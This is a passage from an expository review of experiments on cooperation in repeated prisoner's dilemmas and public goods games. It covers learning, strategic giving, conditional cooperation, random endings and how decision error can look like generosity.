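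Embrey and colleagues show that both patterns can come from the same process. They sort choices by whether they fit a threshold strategy, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, or until the partner defects if that comes sooner, and then defects for the rest of the game. In their own experiment, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. In the earlier experiments, it rose from 52% to 79%.

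This learning makes people look more cooperative at first. A player who means to cooperate for four rounds but often slips will sometimes defect in round 1 or 2. When the slips stop, their first defection comes later, although their plan has not changed. Players who already use thresholds learn to lower them, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. Kagel and McGee (2016) recorded this reasoning in the conversations of two-person teams, who tried to defect one round before their opponents but did not consider that the opponents might be doing the same.

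In the easy eight-round game, average cooperation rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experimenter who had stopped after eight games would have concluded that people learn to cooperate. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often collapsed moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

Thirty games were too few to show the long-run outcome, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, but cooperation in round 5 was only 9% by the thousandth game. In the other three versions, first-round cooperation quickly fell below 10%.

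In simulations that gave the students from the easy version the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, so the payoffs rather than the students explain the difference. In the easy version, cooperating a round or two too long loses a player very little, so the premise that players do exactly what earns the most fails rather harmlessly there, much as it did in Nash's account of the RAND game.

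### Four hundred games in a month

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) used people instead of a simulation. They recruited 113 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play twenty ten-round games a day, with changing partners, on twenty consecutive weekdays. Ninety-four finished, earning $107 on average. The payoffs gave $g = l = 1$, so the required chance of a cooperative partner was only 1/9.

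Cooperation in the last rounds fell for about a week and then almost stopped falling. Day-to-day changes in the round of first defection were statistically significant up to day 7 but not afterwards. People cooperated in more than 84% of all choices in the experiment.

Most players (58 of the 94) began by cooperating as long as their partner did, then gradually moved their first defection to round 10, 9, 8 or 7. The other 36 hardly ever defected first, although they earned less than the rest every day from the second day on. In an exit survey, 33 of these 36 said this was deliberate. Some of the players who changed had started with the same intention. One wrote that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again". In a single session, these players would have looked like conditional cooperators.

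Mao and colleagues then simulated groups with different shares of such "resilient cooperators". With none, the others defected earlier and earlier until nobody cooperated. With 40%, the first defection settled around round 8, as it had among the real players. The tipping point was about 10%. However, the simulation assumes that resilient cooperators never give up, so it cannot test whether they would.

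The pause in unravelling is good evidence that cooperation need not unravel as completely as backward induction predicts, even after 400 games. It is weaker evidence about people's principles, because defecting on a cooperator gained a player only about one cent, judging by average earnings of 2.3 cents a round. Players could also work out that they would meet the same people again, since each session had fewer than 60 members and any two of them would play each other about seven times. And they had volunteered for a month of games, which may have attracted unusually patient or reliable people.

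### Dividing the stakes between two rounds

All these games had the same payoffs in every round. In ordinary life, people who do not yet trust each other can begin with something small, even if they know they will deal with each other only twice.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, studied a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which ten tokens were divided between the rounds. In each round, a player could take that round's tokens or give the partner three times as many. If a round was worth four tokens, for example, the player could take four or give twelve. In earlier sessions, a computer had divided the tokens at random. In the new sessions, both players proposed a division, and the computer used one of the two proposals.

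The formula shows why the division might matter. With five tokens in each round, cooperating until the partner defects beats always defecting if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 1/2. With four tokens in the first round and six in the second, the threshold falls to 1/3, and with one and nine, to 1/18. But the formula assumes that a partner who cooperates in the first round will do so again. When the first round is worth one token, even a player who intends to defect loses little by cooperating in it, and the nine tokens in the second round are a strong incentive to defect then. The best division should therefore put fewer tokens in the first round than in the second, but not so few that players who plan to defect later also cooperate at first.

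Pairs earned the most when about two thirds of the tokens were in the second round, whether the players or the computer chose the division. Players gradually discovered this. In the first six games, 36% of them proposed, on average, putting more than half the tokens in the second round, and in the last six games 54% did. In a longer session of forty games, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

In the second half of the sessions, pairs who chose their own divisions earned about 10% more than pairs with random ones, and about 19% more when the division was close to even. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players learn something about a partner who makes a sensible proposal. Players did cooperate more when they could see that the partner had also proposed a moderate division. The difference may also arise because people who propose moderate divisions are more cooperative to begin with, and the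 experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

### A known ending against the roll of a die

None of these experiments shows how much the announced ending itself changes behavior. Measuring that requires comparing two games of equal length, one with a known last round and one without.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) made the comparison with 390 students at UCLA. Some played games of one, two or four rounds and knew the number in advance. Others played indefinitely repeated games, in which a public roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued. Continuation probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4 give an average of two and four rounds, respectively. The table shows cooperation in the first round, after students had played each kind of game three times.

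| Expected number of rounds | Known length | Die decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 35% | 46% |

An uncertain ending raised first-round cooperation by 18 percentage points in the two-round games and 12 in the four-round games. The gap grew as the known ending approached. In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated when a die decided whether the game would continue, compared with 11% when they knew it was the last round, which is about the same rate as in the one-shot games. Overestimating the length of the games does not explain the extra cooperation under the die. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment to guess the length, 93% gave the right number or a lower one.

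He also used two sets of payoffs. In one, mutual cooperation earned 75 points a round, mutual defection 45, and a lone defector 100. With a continuation probability of 1/2, two players who keep cooperating expect to earn $2 \times 75 = 150$ points each. A player who defects at once earns 100 and then expects one more round of mutual defection, or 145 in total, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the other set, mutual cooperation earned 65 and mutual defection 35. Players then expect 130 points from cooperating and 135 from defecting, so cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

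Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first set and 3% with the second. A difference of five points, or 2.5 cents, is enough to move a game across the line. The two sets have the same value of $K$, the index of conflicting interests described earlier, so a general difference in temptation does not explain the result. Players probably did not do this arithmetic, but they learned from playing which games rewarded cooperation.

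Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play between 23 and 77 indefinitely repeated games. Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium, and even experienced players often failed to achieve it in games where it could.

### Relationships without a known last round

Neighbors, colleagues and trading partners seldom know which meeting will be their last, so the indefinite game is a better model for them. Dal Bó's comparison suggests that experiments with an announced ending underestimate cooperation, especially in later rounds. He also suggests that cooperation in finite games is partly a habit from ordinary life, which players unlearn as they discover that the ending really is fixed. His results fit this idea, since cooperation fell with experience in games of known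 length and rose in games that ended by a die roll after four rounds on average.

Backward induction can work even when the ending is uncertain. If two business partners both know that they cannot deal with each other more than twenty times, they can start the argument from the twentieth deal, even if they will probably stop before then. The argument rarely applies to real relationships because hardly anyone shares a precise upper limit with a partner and knows that the partner accepts it too. Neyman's result suggests that slight doubt about this can be enough to block the argument.

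People outside the laboratory can also respond faster, and often choose whom they deal with and for how long. Friedman and Oprea (2012) found that players cooperated far more when they could react to each other continuously instead of waiting for the next round. Schneider and Weber (2013) let players choose the length of their games. Conditional cooperators were more likely to commit to long games, and players cooperated more in long games they had chosen than in long games the experimenter imposed. Hauk and Nagel (2001) found that letting people refuse to play raised cooperation among those who did play, but not the overall rate when refusals were counted.

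Some relationships have a known ending, such as a tenant's last month or the final delivery under a contract, and the last round of a finite game is the right comparison for those. But the final payment is often the largest, whereas in most experiments the last round is worth the same few cents as the others. Mao and colleagues found that nobody defected in 15 to 20% of their ten-round games, where defecting in round 10 would have gained a player about a cent. A larger final payoff would probably tempt more people to defect, just as pairs in the two-round game earned less when too many tokens were left for the second round.

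## Why contributions to a public good usually fall from round to round

The average contribution in a public goods game usually starts to fall straight away, whereas experienced players of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma often cooperate steadily until near the end. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined 237 repeated games from 129 studies, with 17,940 players in groups of 2 to 100. Players gave an average of 49% of their endowment in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, which would leave about 27% in the tenth. Ledyard's survey (1995) and Zelmer's meta-analysis (2003) had already reported a decline.

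Contributions in the last round are often much lower than this trend suggests. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, cite two experiments in which about 70% of players gave nothing in the last round and the rest gave about 28% of their endowment, for an average of 8% across all players. An experimenter who measures willingness to cooperate by first-round contributions will therefore report a figure several times higher than one who uses the last round.

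### Strategy, disappointment and learning

Selfish players may give early on because it encourages others to give later. Ambrus and Pathak built a model in which some players are selfish, others reciprocate, and everyone knows how many there are of each. (The model by Kreps and colleagues needed players to be unsure of these numbers.) Selfish players give less as the end approaches because fewer rounds remain in which others can give in return, and the reciprocal players then give less too.

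Ambrus and Pathak's data show roughly when a selfish player should stop giving. Their groups had four players and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, so a player loses 0.6 on each unit given. In experienced groups, players gave 0.73 units more in the second round for each extra unit that the other three had given on average in the first. If one player gives an extra unit, the average that each groupmate sees rises by a third of a unit, so the three together give 0.73 more in the next round. That returns $0.4 \times 0.73 = 0.29$ to the player, which is less than the 0.6 lost. If the groupmates keep up this response for three rounds, the player gets back 0.88, which is more than the loss. A selfish player in a ten-round game should then give until round 7 and stop. The 0.73 is probably too high, since members of a friendly group may give a lot in both rounds without influencing each other.

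Contributions can fall without any strategic calculation when some players are conditional cooperators, who base what they give on what others give. If three players in a group of four each give the average of what their groupmates gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything, then three who start at 50% of their endowment give 33% in the second round and 22% in the third. They follow the same rule throughout, but the free rider lowers the average they match.

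Payoff learning is another explanation. Many players may not realise at first that giving loses them money, and learn this by trial and error. If so, contributions would start near the middle of the possible range, as guesses would, and fall gradually towards zero.

| Change to the game | Strategic giving | Conditional cooperation | Payoff learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players get new groupmates every round | Little giving from the start | Giving still falls | Giving still falls |
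| The same group unexpectedly starts again | Giving recovers | Giving recovers if players hope for better | No recovery |
| Players expect a longer game | Giving lasts longer | No change in early rounds | No change in early rounds |
| Players no longer see their own earnings | No change | No change | Slower decline |
| Nobody knows which round is last | No sudden drop at the end | No change | No change |

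### Changing the group and starting again

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tested strategic giving and learning together. Players called Partners stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while players called Strangers got new groupmates every round. Strangers had no strategic reason to give, because they would not be in the same group to benefit from the response. Yet they gave significantly more than Partners, the opposite of what strategic giving predicts.

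Andreoni then restarted the game without warning for both groups. The Partners immediately gave as much as they had in their first round, which they would have had no reason to do if they had learned that giving loses money. The Strangers behaved more like people who had learned this.

This famous result comes from very few people. Andreoni and Croson (2008) report that each run of the experiment had 15 Partners and 20 Strangers, and that Andreoni added the restart only in the second run. He planned ten rounds after the restart but stopped after three to save money. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment with 24 Partners and two sessions of 12 Strangers, and her results were compatible with strategic giving. The restart effect is therefore better supported than Andreoni's finding that Strangers give more.

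Ambrus and Pathak produced the effect many times by building restarts into the design. After every ten rounds, each group had a 25% chance of staying together for another ten. By the later games, the players had been through at least forty rounds. In one session, all 16 members of groups that stayed together gave nothing in the tenth round. In the next round they gave an average of 10.94 units out of 20, and only 19% of them gave nothing.

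In another session, Ambrus and Pathak asked players before each game what they expected their groupmates to give in rounds 1, 5 and 10. Before a restarted game, 69% expected their groupmates to give nothing in round 10. All of these players still gave something in round 1, on average more than half their endowment. Neither naive optimism nor inexperience with the game explains their early contributions.

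Ambrus and Pathak also tested the timing that their model predicts. In two further sessions, players first exchanged gifts in pairs. The researchers classed those who returned the smallest share of what they received as selfish and those who returned the largest share as reciprocal. In the public goods game that followed, the selfish players stopped giving between rounds 5 and 6 on average, and the reciprocal players between rounds 7 and 8. Some of the giving in early rounds seems to be strategic, at least among experienced players.

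### Giving slightly less than everyone else

Conditional cooperation can lower contributions even in a group with no free riders. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured how much each person wanted to give at each level of giving by others. The same people then played a repeated game and stated how much they expected their groupmates to give. Fischbacher and Gächter combined these preferences and expectations to simulate how contributions would change from round to round.

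The simulated contributions fell mainly because most people want to give a little less than the others do, rather than because of changing expectations or the mixture of generous and selfish people. If everyone gave 94% of what the others had given in the previous round, contributions would fall from 49% to 28% over ten rounds, close to the average decline in the 237 games. Everyone could eventually free ride, even though most people are not selfish.

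The account assumes that people's measured willingness to match others is a stable preference. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline, and that this willingness weakens with experience. Some people may also match others because they wrongly think it earns them more money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) take this view in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, where they tried to separate such mistakes from a preference for matching.

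### What players see after each round

In most experiments, players see both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings. Someone whose groupmates give little also earns little, so it is hard to tell which information made them cut back. Burton-Chellew and Guérin gave different groups different information. Their 616 players, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four, with a return of 0.4 and an endowment worth half a Swiss franc a round.

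| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups who saw their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups who saw only contributions. This comparison, between the last row and the second, is the best one because the groups differed only in whether players saw their earnings. Players who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should have made no difference. Yet it made contributions fall 1.5 points a round faster (95% interval 0.4 to 2.5). Strategic giving cannot explain the gap, since contributions were equally visible in both conditions.

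This is good evidence that payoffs drive part of the decline. It is weaker evidence of confusion, because a figure on the screen may also remind people who understand the game that they came to earn money. The experiment also doesn't support Burton-Chellew and Guérin's claim that seeing contributions had a negligible effect. Contributions fell an estimated 0.9 points a round faster when players saw them than when they saw nothing, with an interval from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster. With only 21 groups in the condition without information, the experiment could not rule out a substantial effect.

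Afterwards, the researchers asked 568 players what they had wanted. Of these, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 6% to make more than others, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% to earn the most for the group. These answers fit two of the explanations equally well, because a player who wants money may be slowly learning that giving is a mistake, or may be giving early on to get more back later.

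### The black box

Burton-Chellew and West hid the social dilemma from players. They told players to put virtual coins into a "black box" that would return an uncertain number each round, according to a fixed rule plus chance. The box was really an ordinary public goods game. Each player's coins were pooled with those of other people in the room, and the "chance" was what those people put in.

Players who see only a black box, not other people, have nobody to be generous, fair or strategic towards, so they can learn only from their earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) reports that contributions started at 40 to 50% and fell to about 15% by round 16 in both the first such experiment and the open game.

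The 2021 paper used the box to ask when learning should be quick. A player learns little from their own choices if earnings depend mostly on what groupmates do. Burton-Chellew and West measured a player's influence over their own earnings by dividing the most they can lose by contributing by the whole range of possible earnings. With $n$ players and a marginal per capita return of $m$,

$$\text{influence} = \frac{1-m}{(1-m) + m(n-1)}$$

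With three players and a return of 0.4, the influence of a player's own contribution on their payoff is $0.6/(0.6+0.8)$, or 43%. Raising the return to 0.8 cuts this to 11%, and enlarging the group to twelve instead cuts it to 12%. In an experiment with 216 people, contributions in the first of these setups fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the other two, they were still just over 50% at the end. At most five players suspected that the experiment involved anything social, and 57% wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

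The 237 open games show the same pattern. Contributions fell faster where players had more influence over their earnings, and this single measure predicted the rate of decline better than group size and return did separately. Influence mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned. That makes sense if people learn by comparing earnings, because the groupmate who gives least always earns most.

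Strategic giving would also produce part of this pattern. At a return of 0.8, a player who gives one unit loses only 0.2, and the response that Ambrus and Pathak measured would earn back 0.58 in the next round alone. Selfish players should then give until the second-last round, so a higher return should slow the decline even if everyone fully understands the game. This calculation doesn't imply that larger groups should keep giving for longer, so the effect of group size is better evidence for learning than the effect of the return is.

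The black box shows that learning alone can produce the usual decline, although other causes may produce it in the open game. In a short experiment, an experimenter could also easily mistake slow learning for lasting goodwill, because contributions may hold steady at first. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) extended the two difficult boxes from 16 to 40 rounds, with computers choosing at random in place of the hidden groupmates. Players were putting in 9.4 coins out of 20 in one box and 9.7 in the other after 16 rounds, but only 6.2 and 5.4 after 40.

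### Random endings and longer games

In Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemmas, students cooperated more when a die decided when the game ended than when they knew its length. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison with a public good in *An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games*. As players gained experience, a known ending sharply reduced giving in the final round, but cooperation over the whole game did not differ consistently.

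In theory, a random ending can sustain full cooperation in a public goods game as well. Suppose four players have 20 units each, and every unit given returns 0.4 to each player. Each earns 32 a round if all give everything and 20 if nobody gives. A player who stops giving while the others continue earns 44. If the others then stop too, that player has gained 12 once and loses 12 in each later round, so cooperating earns at least as much on average when the chance of another round is a half or more. But a player who responds to a free rider by giving nothing also hurts the two who kept giving, which cannot happen in a two-person game. This may be why the uncertain ending helped pairs more than groups.

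The length of the game has a clearer effect. Ambrus and Pathak cite an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) in which players who faced more rounds kept contributing for longer and gave more in total. If giving depended only on experience, contributions in round 10 would be much the same whether the game had ten rounds or forty. In the black box, the rate of decline did not differ significantly between the short and long games, so the number of rounds left probably matters to players in the open game, as strategic giving predicts. But Burton-Chellew and West compared the two boxes where people learned slowly, so a modest difference would have been hard to see.

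### Two paths in Honduran villages

Much of this evidence comes from students who play for small sums and know which round is the last. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a ten-round game with 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras. The players were in fixed, anonymous groups of five from their own village, with a return of 0.4, and did not know how many rounds there would be. They earned between 98 and 290 lempiras, in an area where a day's cash income is about 50.

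The average contribution still fell, from just over 7 to about 6 of the 12 lempiras that players received each round. That is roughly one percentage point a round, well under half the usual rate. The share of players who gave nothing rose only from 6% to 9%, and the number who gave everything hardly changed. Contributions can therefore fall even without an announced ending. The stakes, the missing end date and the players being neighbors could each have slowed the decline, but the experiment varied none of them.

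Players did not all follow this average. Papamichalis and colleagues compared each player's contributions in the first and last rounds with the first-round average. Of the 1,527 players who began above it, 69% also finished above it, and of the 1,064 who began below it, 82% finished below it. Similarly, a village's chance of finishing high rose steeply with the share of its players who gave more than 5.75 lempiras at the start, and reached 50% when that share was about 60%.

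Much of the pattern could come from people who differ from the beginning and stay different, rather than from groups tipping one way or the other, as the paper's title suggests. Most of the unexplained variation was between individuals, and very little was between villages. Two methods also gave conflicting estimates of how much people follow their groupmates. In one, players give nearly a lempira more for each extra lempira their groupmates gave in the previous round, and in the other they barely respond. The two paths are not clearly separate either, because a third of the players whom a clustering method assigned to the high path finished below the first-round average.

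The decline is not universal. It describes the average of many players, and individual groups and people often depart from it. In Lausanne, 17% of the groups who saw only each other's contributions finished higher than they had started. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) sorted 2,938 players by the shape of their contributions over time, then estimated when each type was trying to cooperate and when it was not. They classed 21.4% as "switchers", who moved back and forth between the two. A switcher may give nothing in one round and contribute again in the next, even though the average falls smoothly.

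### Which round shows how willing people are to cooperate

First-round contributions overstate cooperation because they include gifts that selfish players make in the hope of a return, and contributions from people who have not yet worked out that giving costs them money. By the last round, nobody can gain from encouraging others, and most players have had time to learn. But a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others will give nothing, even if they would contribute in a more cooperative group. This is how 16 players could give nothing in one round and 10.94 units in the next without having become more generous.

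Conditional cooperators' willingness to cooperate depends on what others do, so no single round can measure it. The strategy method comes closer, because participants state how much they would give at every level of giving by the others. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such studies that classed 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free riders. Any misunderstanding of the game affects these figures, so people should at least have some practice before they answer. An experimenter who has only a repeated game should report its first and last rounds separately. The first round is the better guide to how people behave in an unfamiliar situation, if the experimenter wants to predict the effects of mistakes and strategy too.

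Giving that continues into a known last round is the best evidence in a repeated game that some people cooperate whatever the others do. But some of it should be attributed to error, because about 4% of players still put all their coins into the first black box in its final round, when they had no idea that anyone else could benefit.

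## Random choice that looks like cooperation

In an ordinary public goods game, the experimenter would have recorded the last coins in the black box as generosity. A selfish player's best choice is to contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less, so every slip or guess raises the average. Economists call a best choice at the end of the range a corner solution, and the bias it creates the corner problem.

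A player who picks an amount at random gives half the endowment on average. If 30% of a group choose at random and the other 70% are careful and selfish, the group gives 15% of its money although nobody in it cares about anybody else. In a prisoner's dilemma the same group would cooperate 15% of the time.

Randomness this crude cannot explain all giving, because nearly every player would have to guess to produce the 49% that people give on average in first rounds. But only 16% of players would need to guess to produce the 8% that Ambrus and Pathak cite for last rounds, so the corner problem is most serious where cooperation is low. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, argue that the corner problem had led researchers to overstate both altruism and strategic giving.

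### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

People who make mistakes probably do not choose completely at random. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, assume that players make a mistake less often the more it costs them. Their model is a version of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players choose an option more often the more it pays, but they do not always choose the best one, and their expectations allow for other players' mistakes.

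In the standard public goods game, a player with endowment $e$ who contributes $c$ expects to earn $e - (1-m)c$ plus a share of what the others give. That share is the same whatever the player does, so it drops out, and

$$\text{probability of contributing } c \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-m)\,c}{\mu}\right)$$

The numerator $(1-m)c$ is what the contribution costs the player, and $\mu$ measures error in units of money. When $\mu$ is close to zero, players almost always give nothing. When it is very large, every amount is equally likely. If players can contribute any amount from 0 to $e$, the average contribution is

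$$\frac{\mu}{1-m} - \frac{e}{\exp\!\big((1-m)e/\mu\big) - 1}$$

Suppose selfish players each have 20 tokens, get back $m = 0.5$ tokens for each token they give, and choose with noise $\mu$ worth 5 tokens. Giving all 20 tokens loses a player 10 tokens, which makes it about a seventh as likely as giving nothing. The players still give 6.9 tokens on average, or 34% of the endowment.

If the return rises to 0.75, giving costs half as much, mistakes become more common, and the average contribution rises to 42%. The fact that contributions rise with the marginal per capita return therefore doesn't show that players are thinking about what the others receive.

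The number of players is more informative because it does not change the cost of giving, so error alone would produce no effect. Yet in the experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and colleagues that Anderson and colleagues reanalysed, average contributions at a return of 0.3 rose from 6% in groups of four to 23% in groups of ten and 58% in groups of forty. Anderson and colleagues therefore added concern for others to the model. They estimated that players valued another person's dollar at about 7 cents and that $\mu$ was 2.6 cents. With 39 other members, contributing a dollar costs the giver 70 cents and brings the others \$11.70, which the giver values at 78 cents, so giving is worthwhile. With three other members, it brings them only 90 cents, which the giver values at 6 cents.

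This is reasonable evidence that generosity exists alongside error, though it depends on the return. At a return of 0.75, group size had no effect in the same experiments, and the estimates showed no sign that players cared about others.

### What the model implies about stakes

If $\mu$ is a fixed sum of money, higher stakes should reduce giving, because every mistake costs more. The table continues the example above with illustrative numbers. Anderson and colleagues did not make this calculation.

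| Stakes multiplied by | Average contribution, $m = 0.5$ | Average contribution, $m = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 42% |
| 2 | 23% | 34% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% |

In the model with a fixed $\mu$ and identical players, raising the stakes fivefold cuts the average contribution from 6.9 tokens to 2, a fall of about 24 percentage points. The Cape Town pupils, who had the same endowment and return, gave about a third of their tokens at both stakes. Their results are consistent with a fall of about 13 points but not one of 24, so the model is wrong about Cape Town.

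Making every player equally generous doesn't help. Generosity lowers the net cost of giving, but the higher stakes still multiply that net cost by five. If all players are alike, any version of the model that gives 34% at low stakes gives 10% at high stakes.

The random-choice explanation could still hold if players differ. Suppose that three quarters of the pupils are selfish, a quarter value others' money two thirds as much as their own, and $\mu$ is worth 2 tokens. At low stakes, the selfish pupils give 19% and the generous ones 81%, which averages 35%. At fivefold stakes, they give 4% and 96%, which averages 27%. The experiment could have missed this fall of 8 points. Higher stakes would then make individual choices more extreme while changing the average only a little, so experimenters should report the distribution of contributions at each stake as well as the average.

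The model also remains plausible if $\mu$ grows with the stakes. People may judge a loss relative to the sums on offer, so that losing a tenth of the endowment feels equally minor whatever the endowment's size. Comparing $\mu$ across experiments supports this. In the British sessions run by Struwe and colleagues, people had £2 each and gave about 45% of it when the return was 0.4. For error alone to explain that, $\mu$ would have to be about £2, roughly a hundred times the 2.6 cents that Anderson and colleagues estimated. Some of the gap must reflect experience, since that estimate comes from the last five rounds of ten-round games and the British players chose only once. But $\mu$ would be unlikely to differ this much if it were a fixed sum of money.

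With $\mu$ at £2, doubling the return to 0.8 should raise contributions only from 45% to 48%, because the cost of giving everything is small compared with £2 at either return. Struwe and colleagues' finding that contributions stayed flat is therefore weak evidence against random error. Their finding that people's contributions closely tracked what they expected others to give is better evidence, because others' contributions make no difference in the formula.

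### Moving the selfish choice away from zero

Researchers can separate error from generosity if the selfish choice lies between giving nothing and giving everything. Players can then err in both directions, while generous players should still give more than the selfish amount. Keser (1996), in *Voluntary contributions to a public good*, made each additional token that a player kept worth less than the one before. With 20 tokens, a selfish player did best by contributing 7, whatever the others did. Average contributions stayed above 7 throughout the 25 rounds and were 8.9 tokens in the last five.

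Keser reasoned that errors up and down should cancel out, so the excess could not be error. Anderson and colleagues disagree because, although equal errors up and down reduce earnings equally in this game, there are 13 tokens of room above the best choice and only 7 below it, so mistakes still raise the average. In their model, the average always lies between the selfish choice and half the endowment, here between 7 and 10 tokens.

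Isaac and Walker's later experiments tested this more sharply by setting the selfish equilibrium contribution at 19%, 50% or 80% of the endowment. Players gave more than the equilibrium amount when it was low, about that amount when it was in the middle, and less when it was high, which generosity cannot explain.

*Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, a review by Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, finds that average contributions in these games often stay near half the endowment regardless of where the selfish choice lies. In most of the games, players made the equilibrium choice no more than about a third of the time. Laury and Holt's survey, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2008), examines whether leftover noise at the boundary keeps contributions above zero in the standard game.

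However, these games may produce more mistakes than the standard one. Most use smoothly curved payoffs, so a player who misses the best choice by a token loses almost nothing and has little reason to find it. The payoffs are also harder to explain. Menietti and colleagues prefer a game in which the return to giving is constant up to the selfish choice and then drops to a lower level. In groups of four, players who could give 0 to 10 made the selfish choice 51% of the time when it was 3 and 59% when it was 7.

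The average contribution was 4.08 in the game where the selfish choice was 3, and 6.67 in the game where it was 7. Both selfish choices are two units from the middle of the range, and the experimenters designed the games so that moving towards the middle reduced earnings equally in both. The excess of 1.08 in the first game can therefore be roughly divided between error and generosity. If error pulls both averages towards the middle by the same amount and generosity raises both equally, error adds about 0.7 units and generosity about 0.4. Generosity may add less when the selfish choice is 7, because the group's earnings peak at 9, only two units higher. If it adds nothing there, error accounts for about 0.3 units of the excess in the first game and generosity for 0.75. Under these two assumptions, generosity explains between about a third and 70% of the apparent cooperation in the first game.

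Contributing less than the selfish choice in these games is a mistake, because it leaves both the giver and the others worse off. Players made this mistake in 1% of choices when the selfish choice was 3 and in 24% when it was 7. If the mistakes came from players picking any number from 0 to 10 at random, about 4% of players would be guessing in the first game and 38% in the second. More likely, unsure players choose something near the middle, such as 5, which looks generous when the selfish choice is 3 but is an obvious mistake when it is 7.

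Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, used these two games to re-examine a well-known claim that people are generous by instinct. The claim rests on standard public goods games, in which people who decide quickly often give more. Fast deciders again gave more than slow ones when the selfish choice was low, but they gave less when it was high. Fast deciders gave about the same amount in both games, while slow deciders responded to the incentives. The pattern was the same when the experimenters imposed time limits or delays, which makes it unlikely that the fast deciders were simply a different kind of person. The result was also the same in a simpler game without the unusual payoffs, in which each player earned the most by giving everything.

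In games like that last one, where the selfish choice is to give everything, the corner problem is reversed, and every mistake looks like selfishness or spite. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Nakamura reported a good deal of free riding in such a game, which they called a "spite dilemma". An earlier report by Saijo and Yamaguchi, apparently on the same experiments, found that players contributed 27% when the selfish choice was zero and only 58% when it was everything. They missed the selfish choice by more when giving would have earned them more, the opposite of what we would expect from generous people who sometimes err. The experimenters ran the games by hand in groups of seven, with 20 seconds for each decision, and contributions depended on which instructions players read, so haste or misunderstanding may explain part of the shortfall.

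### Changing what a kept token is worth

An experimenter can change the selfish choice from round to round for each player, instead of moving it for everyone. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, put Caltech students in groups of four for ten rounds at a time. A token in the pot earned every member a fixed 3, 6, 10 or 15 points. A token a player kept earned only that player between 1 and 20 points, drawn at random each round.

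If the pot pays each player 10 points per token given, a player who wants to earn the most should give a token worth 7 and keep one worth 13. A generous player would also give some tokens worth more than 10, but a player who is only careless would sometimes give those and sometimes keep tokens worth less than 10. Each player's choices over many rounds therefore show the token value above which they stop giving and how often they depart from that rule.

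When giving earned players more than keeping, they still kept about 4% of the time. The experiment also tested the opposite mistake. When the pot paid 3 points and a kept token was worth more than 12, even a generous player should have kept it, because a player who gave lost more than the whole group gained. Inexperienced players made this mistake about as often as the first one. Experienced players made it once in 129 chances.

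The single rule that best fits all the choices is to give when a kept token is worth less than 1.1 times what the pot pays each member. This rule misclassified 12.5% of decisions. The selfish cut-off is 1.0. People differ, and when each player was given their own cut-off, 56% of the observations fitted the selfish one best.

Palfrey and Prisbrey's players therefore gave much less than players in standard games. The students and the laboratory don't explain the difference, because when the researchers gave everyone at Caltech the same fixed value, with a return of 0.3, contributions started high and fell, as they had for Isaac and Walker. When token values varied, contributions at that return were close to the error rate. Showing players one another's token values also made hardly any difference.

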